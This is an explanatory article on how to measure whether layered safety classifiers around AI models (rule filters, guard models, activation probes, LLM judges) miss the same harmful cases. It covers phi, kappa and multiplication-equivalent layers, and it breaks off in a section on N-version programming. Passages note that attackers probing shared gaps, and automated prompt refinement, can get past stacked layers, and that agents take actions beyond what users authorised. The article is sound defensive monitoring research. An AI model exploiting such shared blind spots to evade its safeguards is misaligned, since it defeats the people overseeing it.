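# Measuring whether layered safety classifiers make the same errors

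## Detection layers and the assumption that their errors multiply

Layered safety classifiers are detectors that developers place around an AI model to catch harmful requests, harmful answers and dangerous actions. Each detector is a *layer*, and a deployment's layers together form the *stack*, which has a fixed order and a fixed rule for combining the layers' verdicts. Developers use several layers because every known detector misses some harmful cases, and they hope another layer will catch them. A second layer helps only to the extent that it makes errors on different cases from the first. Engineers have long known that this is true of redundant equipment, and statisticians have long known that it is true of groups of classifiers. The evidence for safeguards around language models is recent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found no earlier work that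 had measured how much the errors of any two such safeguards differ.

### One request and the layers it meets

A security engineer and a criminal might use the same words to ask a chat assistant how a certain piece of malware spreads through an office network.

An input filter checks the text first. The simplest kind is a *rule layer*, which uses no language model and flags any text that matches one of a fixed set of patterns. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one with 174 patterns. A more flexible input filter is a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as harmful or benign.

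If the filter lets the question through, the protected model starts to process it. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Developers collect activations from harmful and benign texts and fit the probe to tell the two apart, often with a method as simple as logistic regression. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a model of 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. Google has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues,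 2026).

An output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's earlier output classifier received only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with one that also receives the user's question, because some answers look harmless on their own.

An *LLM judge*, a general-purpose language model that developers prompt to give a verdict on a case, can also do any of these checks. Developers often use judges with agents, which run commands as well as write text, so the judge checks a proposed action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a probe scans the files and web pages that the agent reads, and a prompted model judges riskier commands before they run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a stack that starts with a model trained to refuse and adds activation classifiers that can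 stop an answer midway, live scanning of certain conversations, and automated searches for patterns across many conversations.

### Misses, false positives and thresholds

A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful input or action that a layer lets through. A *false positive* is a benign input or action that a layer flags. The miss rate is calculated only over harmful cases and the false-positive rate only over benign cases, so neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a layer that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of 0% but a miss rate of 100%.

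Many layers produce a score first and a verdict afterwards. Kramár and colleagues write the verdict of a probe as

flag if σ(f(X) + b) > τ,

where X stands for the activations, f(X) for the raw score that the probe computes from them and b for a constant. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the decision threshold.

In an invented example, a probe scores 100 harmful and 1,000 benign requests. At a threshold of 0.5, 20 harmful requests score too low and 10 benign ones score too high, so the miss rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might cut the misses to 8 and raise the false positives to 45. This exchanges one error for the other without making the probe better or worse, and no threshold removes both errors as long as the scores of harmful and benign requests overlap.

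Developers balance false positives against missed attacks in different ways. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives for ordinary traffic. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues fix the false-positive rate by setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chat conversations, and then compare how many attacks get past. Rule layers and LLM judges often have no numerical threshold, but their developers face the same trade-off when they add a pattern or reword a prompt. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI accepts that the safeguards on its Astra model will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

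A threshold chosen on one kind of traffic may behave differently on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions. With that probe in place, 26% of benign prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones went unanswered, while the model without the probe refused 8%.

### Defence in depth and the multiplication argument

*Defence in depth* means stacking several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear engineering relies on it, and safety researchers often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic that makes the idea attractive. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but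 one time in ten if they always fail on the same occasions.

The general claim is that the probability of a harmful case passing the whole stack equals the product of the layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states it in this form, with the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

With two layers the reasoning is easy to follow. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that both layers miss, and it always equals

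(miss rate of A) × (miss rate of B among the cases that A missed).

If an input filter and an output classifier each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, their joint miss rate depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the output classifier has the same 10% miss rate on the 100 requests the filter missed as on the other 900, so 10 requests get past both layers and the joint miss rate is 1%. But both layers could miss the same 100 requests. The output classifier would then stop nothing that the filter let through, and the joint miss rate would be 10%. If the output classifier's misses were all among the 900 requests that the filter caught, the joint miss rate would be zero. Two layers with 10% miss rates can therefore have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0 to 10%.

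Real layers fall at different points in that range. Yang ran a rule layer and several LLM judges over 560 agent actions that deserved blocking, and counted an action as caught if a layer passed it to a human. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives 1.4% for the pair, close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that both missed. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions), so each judge missed about half of the actions the other missed. Nobody was adapting attacks to these layers, and an attacker who looked for their shared gaps could get past both more often than either figure suggests.

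Developers tend to claim the benefit of layering in their own stacks without reporting a joint miss rate. OpenAI calls its stack "more than the sum of its parts". Anthropic writes that the two layers in Claude Code "compound" because malicious text on a web page has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to issue a command that the second classifier accepts, even though that classifier is not shown the malicious text. This is a fair reason to expect the layers to miss different attacks, but the error rates in Anthropic's post are for the command classifier alone, not for both layers together.

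### Three ways to combine layers

How much the overlap matters depends on what the stack does when its layers disagree.

The multiplication argument assumes the *veto rule*, under which the stack blocks a case if any layer flags it. The stack therefore misses a harmful case only if every layer misses it, but blocks a benign case if even one layer flags it. Adding a layer cannot raise the miss rate or lower the false-positive rate, as long as it does not change the other layers' verdicts.

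Under the *confirmation rule*, the stack blocks a case only if a second layer agrees with the first. A benign case is therefore blocked only if both layers wrongly flag it, while a harmful case gets through if either layer misses it. The usual form is a *cascade*, in which a layer that uses little compute checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to one that uses more. The command classifier in Claude Code works this way. Its first stage is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a quick yes or no, and its second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The second stage reduced false positives on the tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but misses on the unauthorised actions rose from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates are rough estimates because they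 come from only 52 cases, but misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

Because a cascade's first stage escalates requests instead of refusing them, its developers can set it to flag requests on weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag nearly all of their known attacks, and it sent about a tenth of traffic to the second stage. In some cascades, the first stage can also classify a request as harmful without confirmation. Kramár and colleagues built one with two thresholds on the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold pass, requests above the upper one are classified as harmful, and those in between go to a language model. This design misses a harmful request if the probe scores it below the lower threshold, or if the score falls between the thresholds and the language model passes it. It used the language model on less than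 10% of requests and missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

*Score averaging* combines the layers' scores before applying a threshold. For exchanges that the probe has already escalated, Anthropic's production system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The scores are logits, so zero means even odds. With a threshold of zero, the stack flags an exchange that the probe scores at +2 and the classifier at −1. If the probe's score is only +0.5, the stack misses a case that the probe alone would have caught. False positives arise the same way, when one layer wrongly gives a harmless exchange a high score and the other's correct score is only slightly negative. Since developers set a new threshold for the average, the stack can also catch a case that both layers narrowly miss. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack exercises, Cunningham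 and colleagues found that averaging the probe and classifier scores let through clearly fewer attacks than using either alone. They tuned the weights on the test data, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should, though equal weights did nearly as well.

For two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 2% of benign ones, the rules give these ranges:

| Rule | Stack misses a harmful case when | Stack flags a benign case when | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
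|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | both layers miss it | either layer flags it | 0–10% (1% if independent) | 2–4% (just under 4% if independent) |
| Confirmation | either layer misses it | both layers flag it | 10–20% (19% if independent) | 0–2% (0.04% if independent) |
| Score averaging | the average falls below the threshold | the average exceeds the threshold | depends on the scores | depends on the scores |

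When two layers miss the same cases, the combined miss rate moves towards the top of its possible range under the veto rule and towards the bottom under the confirmation rule. The confirmation rule misses every case that either layer misses, and there are fewer of these when the misses overlap. For false positives, the directions reverse.

### Redundant and complementary layers

The *added coverage* of a new layer is the set of harmful cases that it catches and the existing stack misses. A layer is *redundant* if it misses most of the cases the stack misses, and so adds little coverage, and *complementary* if it catches a substantial share of them. The difference is one of degree, with no agreed cut-off, and it depends on which layers are already in the stack.

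A study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that the value of adding a layer depends on which layer is already in place. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, in each session, replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of them. Testers caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two had failed independently. This kind of human review is therefore close to redundant as an addition to the classifier. The classifier is a strongly complementary addition to human review, since it caught 800 of the 910 commands that testers let through. Anthropic was arguing for the classifier as the default, and careful reviewers may catch more than these testers, who were not guarding their own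 projects.

Layers that work as differently as a pattern list, a probe and a guard model may still miss the same cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that different failures have to be verified and cannot be inferred from differences between the layers. A layer's misses depend on its inputs and threshold as well as its design, and some cases are hard for every kind of detector. The layers they tested on an open-weight model included a filter that flags improbable text and a probe on one of the model's early layers, which work very differently. Both missed all 800 prompts that an automated attacker had refined, while a guard model blocked 786 of them. The filter and the probe might have given different results at looser thresholds.

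Similar training doesn't reliably indicate whether two classifiers will make the same errors, either. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on part of the data used for their external classifiers, with labels from another classifier in the same family. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores still tracked an external classifier's scores less closely than two external classifiers' scores tracked each other.

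## Measuring how far two layers' errors coincide

To measure how much two layers' errors overlap, an evaluator has to run both layers on the same cases and compare the results case by case, because the overlap can't be determined from their separate error rates. Most of the arithmetic is simple and comes from older work on groups of classifiers. Collecting a clean record and finding enough misses to count are harder.

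### Recording verdicts on the same cases

The evaluator starts with cases that have trusted labels, harmful or benign, and runs every layer on every case. Logs from a live stack cannot replace this step, because a request that the input filter blocks never reaches the output classifier and so gets no output verdict. Evaluators avoid this gap by letting each layer record its verdict without blocking anything. On live traffic this is called shadow deployment, and Cunningham and colleagues used it to measure how often their finished system would flag ordinary conversations.

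Every layer should judge the same text, and that text should not reveal the label. In Yang's collections of agent actions, each action came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that named the threat. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges. In a check on one collection, a judge missed five harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them.

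The layer can also change during a test. Yang requested one version of a judge, but the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with another. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name Yang had logged with each call.

Some verdicts are neither a pass nor a block, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a reviewer stops those actions and 9.8% if there is no reviewer. Without a reviewer, its misses also coincide more with those of the other judges. Yang reports every result both ways.

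Errors in the labels also affect the measurement. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether an answer was harmful. When they repeated identical calls, the grader's yes-or-no verdict changed in 4.7% of pairs. The grader also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those answers as harmless would have put 8 to 12 arbitrary entries into each safeguard's record of 100 cases.

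Wrong labels tend to make layers look more alike than they are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases labeled harmful are really benign. Two good layers will both pass them, and the evaluator will count 10 joint misses that are not errors. If the two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases independently, this roughly doubles the joint misses, from 10 to 20. It is worth having a person read every joint miss before relying on the count.

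### One error table for each class

For each pair of layers, the evaluator fills in one two-by-two table for the harmful cases and another for the benign ones. In an invented test with 1,000 harmful cases, layers A and B each miss 100 and have 46 of those misses in common:

| Harmful cases | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| A catches | 54 | 846 | 900 |
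| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The same test includes 2,500 benign cases, and each layer wrongly flags 50 of them:

| Benign cases | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| A passes | 49 | 2,401 | 2,450 |
| Total | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |

If the layers erred independently, they would share 10 misses (10% of 10% of 1,000) and 1 false positive (2% of 2% of 2,500). They do share 1 false positive, but they share more than four times the predicted number of misses.

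Pooling the two tables hides this difference. Over all 3,500 cases, the correlation between A's and B's verdicts is 0.85. If the layers had shared only 10 misses, it would still have been 0.80. Both layers flag most harmful cases and pass most benign ones, so a high pooled correlation mainly reflects their accuracy.

Scoring each verdict as right or wrong removes the effect of the label, but pooling harmful and benign cases still gives a misleading correlation. In the invented test, the correlation between the two layers' errors is 0.40 on harmful cases, zero on benign cases and 0.28 on the pooled set, a figure that describes neither class. The pooled figure also depends on how many benign cases the evaluator included. With 25,000 benign cases and the same error rates, it drops to 0.07. Shared misses and shared false positives also have different consequences for a stack, so a single figure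 for both would be of little use even if it were stable. Yang counts misses only on the 560 actions that deserved blocking and false positives only on 379 that deserved approval, and leaves 180 borderline actions out of both counts.

### Phi and the joint miss rate

The usual measure of overlap is *phi* (φ), the correlation between two yes/no records on the same cases. The evaluator writes 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, and then calculates the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns. From the counts in the table, this is

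φ = (both miss × both catch − only A misses × only B misses) / √(A misses × A catches × B misses × B catches).

For the harmful cases in the invented test, φ = (46 × 846 − 54 × 54) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) = 36,000 / 90,000 = 0.40. φ is about 0 when the layers' errors are independent and 1 when the layers miss exactly the same cases. A negative φ means the layers share fewer misses than chance would produce.

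Phi connects directly to the joint miss rate. For columns of zeros and ones, the covariance is the joint miss rate minus the product of the separate miss rates, p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of each column is √(p(1−p)). A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the prediction of the multiplication argument, and the second corrects for overlap. In the invented test, they are 0.01 and 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.036, which add up to 4.6%, or 46 cases. The formula is exact for any two error records on the same inputs. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it describes layers that run side by side. If a layer in a running stack rewrites the prompt or adds instructions to it, the next layer receives a different input.

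In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, which compares image classifiers with human observers, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove a result that helps interpret such a number. It concerns Cohen's kappa, a related statistic that equals φ when both error rates are the same. In that case, a value of 0.40 is what we would see if B copied A's result on 40% of cases and answered independently on the rest. Of A's 100 misses, B would copy 40 and independently miss 10% of the other 60, for a total of 46 shared misses. Two layers can produce this value without either one actually copying the other.

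The same φ raises the joint miss rate further above the rate that independence predicts, in relative terms, when the layers are more accurate. With a φ of 0.40, two layers that each miss half of all harmful cases jointly miss 35%, which is 1.4 times the predicted 25%. Two layers that each miss 10% jointly miss 4.6%, which is 4.6 times the predicted 1%. Two layers that each miss 1% jointly miss about 0.41%, which is about 41 times the predicted 0.01%. A developer who multiplies two very low miss rates can therefore underestimate the joint miss rate by a large factor even if the correlation looks moderate.

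Phi can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal. If A misses 50 of 1,000 cases and B misses 200, at least 150 of B's misses must be cases that A catches. Yang gives the maximum for a smaller miss rate p₁ and a larger one p₂:

φ_max = √(p₁(1−p₂) / (p₂(1−p₁))).

If layer A has a miss rate of 5% and layer B has a miss rate of 20%, the largest possible φ (φ_max) is 0.46. At that value, B misses every case that A misses, so B adds nothing to A under the veto rule. If the two layers had equal miss rates, a φ of 0.46 would mean that each catches about half of what the other misses. Yang therefore reports φ/φ_max alongside φ, so that readers can compare pairs with different miss rates.

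### Other measures of agreement

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to φ. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten, all calculated from records of right and wrong answers. Several are useful for safeguards.

The *Q statistic* has the same numerator as φ, the difference between two products, but divides it by the sum of those products:

Q = (both miss × both catch − only A misses × only B misses) / (both miss × both catch + only A misses × only B misses).

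*Cohen's kappa* starts with the share of cases on which the two layers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong. It subtracts the share on which independent layers with the same miss rates would agree, then divides by the largest possible value of that difference. In the invented test, the layers agree on 89.2% of harmful cases and independent layers would agree on 82%, so kappa is (0.892 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.40.

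The *double-fault rate* is the share of cases that both layers get wrong. On harmful cases, this is the joint miss rate. The *conditional miss rate* is the share of layer A's misses that layer B also misses. Reliability engineers use a similar ratio, the beta factor, for the chance that the cause of one component's failure also makes its backups fail.

The table compares these measures for the invented pair and for the pair with miss rates of 5% and 20%, in which the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses.

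| Measure | 100 and 100 misses, 46 shared | 50 and 200 misses, 50 shared |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| φ/φ_max | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Double-fault rate | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Conditional miss rate | 46% either way | 100% of the stronger layer's misses, 25% of the weaker layer's |

Kappa is lower for the pair on the right, although its overlap is complete. Klein and colleagues explain that kappa combines how often the layers err together with how closely their error rates match, and that it can never be high for layers of very different accuracy. They recommend always reading it alongside the error rates.

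Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and equals 0 for independent classifiers. But their classifiers made many errors, and Q is unreliable when errors are rare. If two layers each miss 5 of 500 harmful cases and share none of those misses, Q is −1, its minimum, which indicates that the errors are as complementary as possible. Yet independent layers would share only 0.05 misses on average, so finding none is almost no evidence of complementary errors. Phi is −0.01 for the same counts, which describes them more accurately.

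The conditional miss rate is the easiest measure to use when choosing a second layer, because it shows how much of what the first layer misses the second would also miss. If A is already in place and B misses 46% of what A misses, then B will catch the other 54%. The rate depends on which layer is already in place. In the pair on the right, the stronger layer catches 75% of the weaker one's misses, while the weaker layer catches none of the stronger one's.

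### Whether diversity predicts the performance of a group

Kuncheva and Whitaker also ran four experiments to test whether any of their ten measures predicts how well a group of classifiers performs. The experiments mostly used majority voting, in which the group gives the answer that most members give.

In the first, they generated artificial records for groups of three, five and nine classifiers that were each right 60% or 70% of the time, with nearly the same dependence between every pair in a group. Every measure predicted the gain from voting with a rank correlation of about 0.94 or more. They then listed all 563 possible groups of three classifiers that are each right on exactly 18 of 30 cases, without requiring the pairs to be equally dependent. The rank correlations fell to about 0.5 for most measures. In one of these groups, the average correlation between members was slightly negative,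 which should have indicated a gain from voting, but the majority vote was right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each member.

The results for real classifiers were weaker still. Across 14,700 groups of three classifiers trained on breast cancer data, the correlation between diversity and the gain from majority voting ranged from 0.17 to 0.38, depending on how diversity was measured. For groups of nine classifiers trained on two other data sets, the average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that it is right to want diverse classifiers, but that nobody had yet found a measure of diversity that helps much in building a better group.

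The double-fault rate did better than most of the other measures, and in several tests it had the strongest link with majority voting. Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double-fault rate and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread over the cases correlated reasonably well with voting accuracy. They were not surprised, since both measures are indirectly connected to the group's accuracy.

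Safeguards usually combine under the veto rule instead of a majority vote, so the negative result applies to larger stacks but not to two layers that run side by side. With two such layers, the double-fault rate on harmful cases is the stack's miss rate, which leaves nothing to predict. In larger stacks, the pairwise figures no longer determine the miss rate. Suppose a third layer, C, also misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful cases and shares 46 misses with A and 46 with B. Every pair then has a φ of 0.40. The three layers might all miss the same 46 cases, which gives the stack a miss rate of 4.6%, or there might be no case that all three miss. An evaluator who wants the miss rate of a three-layer stack has to count the cases that all three miss.

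### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang proposes a measure that works for stacks of any size. The number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*, n_mult, is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates:

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product. If each of n independent layers misses a share g of harmful cases, together they miss gⁿ. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the formula. In the invented test, n_mult = ln(0.046) / ln(0.10) = 1.34. The two layers stop as much as 1.34 independent layers would, so the second layer provides about a third of the benefit expected from multiplying their miss rates. Ecologists use the same idea when they express a community's diversity as a number of equally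 common species.

Independent layers give an n_mult equal to the number of layers, and layers that share fewer misses than chance would produce give more. The lowest possible value is usually above 1. Since the joint miss rate cannot exceed the miss rate of the most accurate layer, the floor is

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate).

The floor equals 1 only when all layers have the same miss rate. For miss rates of 5% and 20%, the geometric mean is 10% and the floor is ln(0.05) / ln(0.10) = 1.30. A pair with these miss rates and complete overlap therefore has an n_mult of 1.30, hardly lower than the 1.34 of the invented pair with 46 shared misses, whose floor is 1. To account for the different floors, Yang rescales the result as (n_mult − floor) / (number of layers − floor), which gives 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independence. The invented pair scores 0.34 on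 this scale.

A very weak layer makes n_mult very hard to interpret. Yang tested a list of 50 blocked patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. When Yang paired it with the judges, the floors were between 1.83 and 1.88, so complete overlap and full independence were less than 0.2 apart. The observed values were between 1.91 and 1.97, which would look excellent to a reader who didn't know the floors.

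The joint miss rate is a better measure of a stack's safety than n_mult, which can be higher for a stack that lets more attacks through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have an n_mult of 2 and let a quarter through. Two layers that each miss 2%, with half of their misses in common, have an n_mult of only 1.18 and let 1% through. n_mult is useful for comparing pairs with similar miss rates. Yang, for example, finds values of about 1.2 to 1.4 for two LLM judges and 1.9 to 2.1 for a rule layer with a judge, counting an escalation to a human as a miss.

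### Layers that produce scores

Counting misses discards some of the information in a layer's scores. A harmful request that scores just below the threshold counts as one miss, the same as a request that scores close to zero.

Rank correlation uses all the scores. The evaluator ranks the harmful cases from the lowest score to the highest, once for each layer, and then correlates the two sets of ranks. Suppose A ranks five harmful requests 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and B ranks the same requests 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. With d as the difference between the two ranks of a request and n as the number of requests, Spearman's formula is

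rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Four requests differ by one place, so the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ranks are convenient because layers score on different scales. A probe might produce raw values between −10 and 10, and a guard model might produce probabilities between 0 and 1, but converting one scale to the other doesn't change the order of the cases.

As with the error tables, the evaluator should compute the rank correlation separately for harmful and benign cases. Two good classifiers will both score nearly all harmful cases above nearly all benign ones, so their scores will have a strong rank correlation over the pooled set regardless of how they correlate within each class.

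The correlation within each class determines how much a stack gains from averaging scores. A common measure of a score's quality is its *separation*, the distance between the average harmful score and the average benign score, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Take two scores with the same distance D between the averages, the same variance s² in each class and a correlation ρ within each class. Averaging them leaves the distance at D, because both scores have that distance already. It changes the variance to

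(s² + s² + 2ρs²) / 4 = s²(1 + ρ) / 2,

so the separation grows from D/s to (D/s) × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

Averaging two layers' scores improves the separation by about 5% if their correlation is 0.8 and by about 20% if it is 0.4. The improvement would be 41% if the scores were uncorrelated, and there would be none if they were perfectly correlated. Even a small improvement in separation can considerably reduce misses. If the scores follow a bell curve and each has a separation of 3, a single layer with a false-positive rate of 1% misses 25% of harmful cases. At the same false-positive rate, the average of two such scores misses about 20% if their correlation is 0.8, and about 10% if it is 0.4.

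The formula uses the ordinary correlation between scores, which is close to the rank correlation if the scores follow a bell curve but may differ from it otherwise. It also assumes that the scores are equally good. If one is much worse, averaging them equally can do worse than using the better score alone, so the developer has to choose unequal weights.

Kuncheva and Whitaker quote a related result by Tumer and Ghosh for averages of any number of classifiers. It concerns a classifier's extra error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Averaging L equally good classifiers multiplies this extra error by (1 + δ(L − 1)) / L, where δ is the correlation between their outputs. For two classifiers this is (1 + δ)/2, the same factor as for the variance. As L grows, the factor approaches δ, so averaging any number of classifiers with a correlation of 0.4 can remove at most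 60% of the extra error. The derivation uses independence assumptions that don't hold for real classifiers, and Kuncheva and Whitaker note that nobody knew how much this affects the result.

Both formulas are consistent with the gain Cunningham and colleagues got by averaging the scores of their probe and external classifier, which they describe as capturing complementary signals.

The correlation between two layers' scores can differ from the correlation between their errors (φ), though. Misses come only from the harmful cases with the lowest scores, while the score correlation over all harmful cases depends mostly on the rest. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 among harmful cases, φ is about 0.51 when each layer's threshold produces a 10% miss rate. For the same scores, φ falls to about 0.37 when the thresholds produce a 1% miss rate.

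Two layers' scores can correlate highly overall because the layers agree on which blunt requests are worst, even if they miss quite different disguised requests. Scores can also look unrelated on most cases but both be low for one particular kind of attack. A developer who plans to average the scores should look at the correlation within each class, while one who plans to use a veto rule should count the shared misses at the thresholds they will use.

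### How many cases a measurement needs

The precision of φ depends mainly on the number of misses, and good layers produce few. In the invented test of 1,000 harmful cases, φ is 0.40, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.49. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.7, or from slight overlap to serious redundancy.

Klein and colleagues recommend *bootstrapping* to obtain such intervals. The evaluator draws cases at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep a case's two verdicts together, because drawing them separately would destroy the overlap the evaluator wants to measure. For kappa, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, and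 wider ones for classifiers that are nearly always right. When they applied the method to published comparisons of image classifiers, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed had 100 harmful requests, and their typical interval for φ was 0.34 wide.

With 46 joint misses in 1,000 cases, an exact binomial interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 3.4% to 6.1%. Yang converts such intervals into intervals for n_mult. Here, the n_mult interval would run from about 1.2 to 1.5 if we treat each layer's own miss rate as known.

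#### When a layer or a pair has no misses

Phi is undefined if either layer misses every case or none, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Kappa is undefined if neither layer ever errs, and it is always 0 if exactly one of them is perfect. Klein and colleagues warn that this distorts estimates from small samples. When errors are rare, some bootstrap draws contain no errors by one of the classifiers, and the zeros from those draws pull the estimate below its true value.

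Recording errors differently can hide the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded whether the model gave a harmful answer, instead of whether the safeguard blocked the prompt. By this measure, the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a φ of exactly 1. Both had let all 800 attack prompts through, so both records show only which prompts the unprotected model answered harmfully, though the result could be mistaken for perfect overlap between two detectors. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the model without any safeguard on the same prompts, which immediately exposes such cases.

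If two layers share no misses, φ and n_mult are of little help, and the evaluator can only put an upper limit on the joint miss rate. With n harmful cases and no joint miss, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, because a joint miss rate of 3/n would still produce no joint miss about 5% of the time. In one of Yang's collections, the rule layer shared no misses with any judge on 129 harmful actions, so the joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The rule layer missed 6.2% of those actions, so a judge that independently missed 10% would share fewer than one miss with it on average. The absence of shared misses therefore doesn't show that the layers complement each other unusually well. An evaluator would need about 3,000 harmful cases without a joint miss to show with the same confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%.

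Very small counts of joint misses are nearly as uninformative as zero. Yang treats any result based on five or fewer joint misses as a bound instead of an estimate. For the stacks with only two joint misses, about 14% of the bootstrap draws contained none.

#### Dividing the cases into groups

A positive overall φ can come entirely from mixing easy and hard cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful requests are plain and 200 are disguised. Both layers catch every plain request, and each misses half of the disguised ones, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 100 requests, and 50 of these are the same for both. The overall φ is 0.44, even though φ is zero among the disguised requests and neither layer misses a plain one.

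The overall figure is still correct for traffic with this mixture, and 50 harmful requests get through. But the figure would be different for traffic with more disguised requests. Replacing B with another layer that also fails on half of the disguised requests would change little. Evaluators should therefore make a separate table for each type of attack and each source of cases. If the separate tables are small, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel method combines them into one estimate without comparing cases from different groups. Yang used it to check whether the overlap between LLM judges came only from pooling three collections of unequal difficulty, and found that it did not.

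#### Why a non-significant result does not establish independence

A significance test calculates how often independent layers would share at least as many misses as the evaluator observed. With a small sample, the test can fail to detect a substantial overlap. Suppose two layers each miss 10 of 100 harmful cases and share 3 misses. That is three times as many as independence predicts, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small two-by-two tables, gives a p-value of 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05.

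An evaluator who claims that two layers err independently has to show that any remaining overlap is below a limit fixed in advance. Yang tried to show this for the rule layer and four judges, none of which had shown significant overlap with it. Yang set the limit on the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that B misses a case A missed, divided by the odds that B misses a case A caught. The odds ratio is 1 if the errors are independent and about 13 for the invented pair with 46 shared misses. Yang required the 90% interval for each judge's odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2.

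None of the four pairs passed. One pair's interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data were compatible with anything from fairly complementary errors to heavy overlap. Three of the pairs had samples too small to pass even with an observed odds ratio of exactly 1. All four pairs met a looser limit that Yang had also set, a φ below 0.30. But two LLM judges whose misses clearly overlapped, with an odds ratio of 8.5, met it too, so Yang discarded the limit. Yang concludes that the study detected no overlap between the rule layer and the judges but did not establish independence.

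Zero is also the wrong baseline when an attacker adapts to each layer separately, because two runs of the same attack against an unprotected model already succeed on many of the same requests. The evaluator should then compare φ with the correlation between two such runs.

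## Why separately built detectors miss the same cases

Engineers of aircraft and railway systems asked whether separately built components fail separately long before language models had safeguards. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a voter compares the programs' outputs on every input. Advocates of the method expected separate teams to make different mistakes. Swedish State Railways ran two such programs for its signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red whenever the programs disagreed. Interest in the method has revived now that language models have made extra versions easier to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

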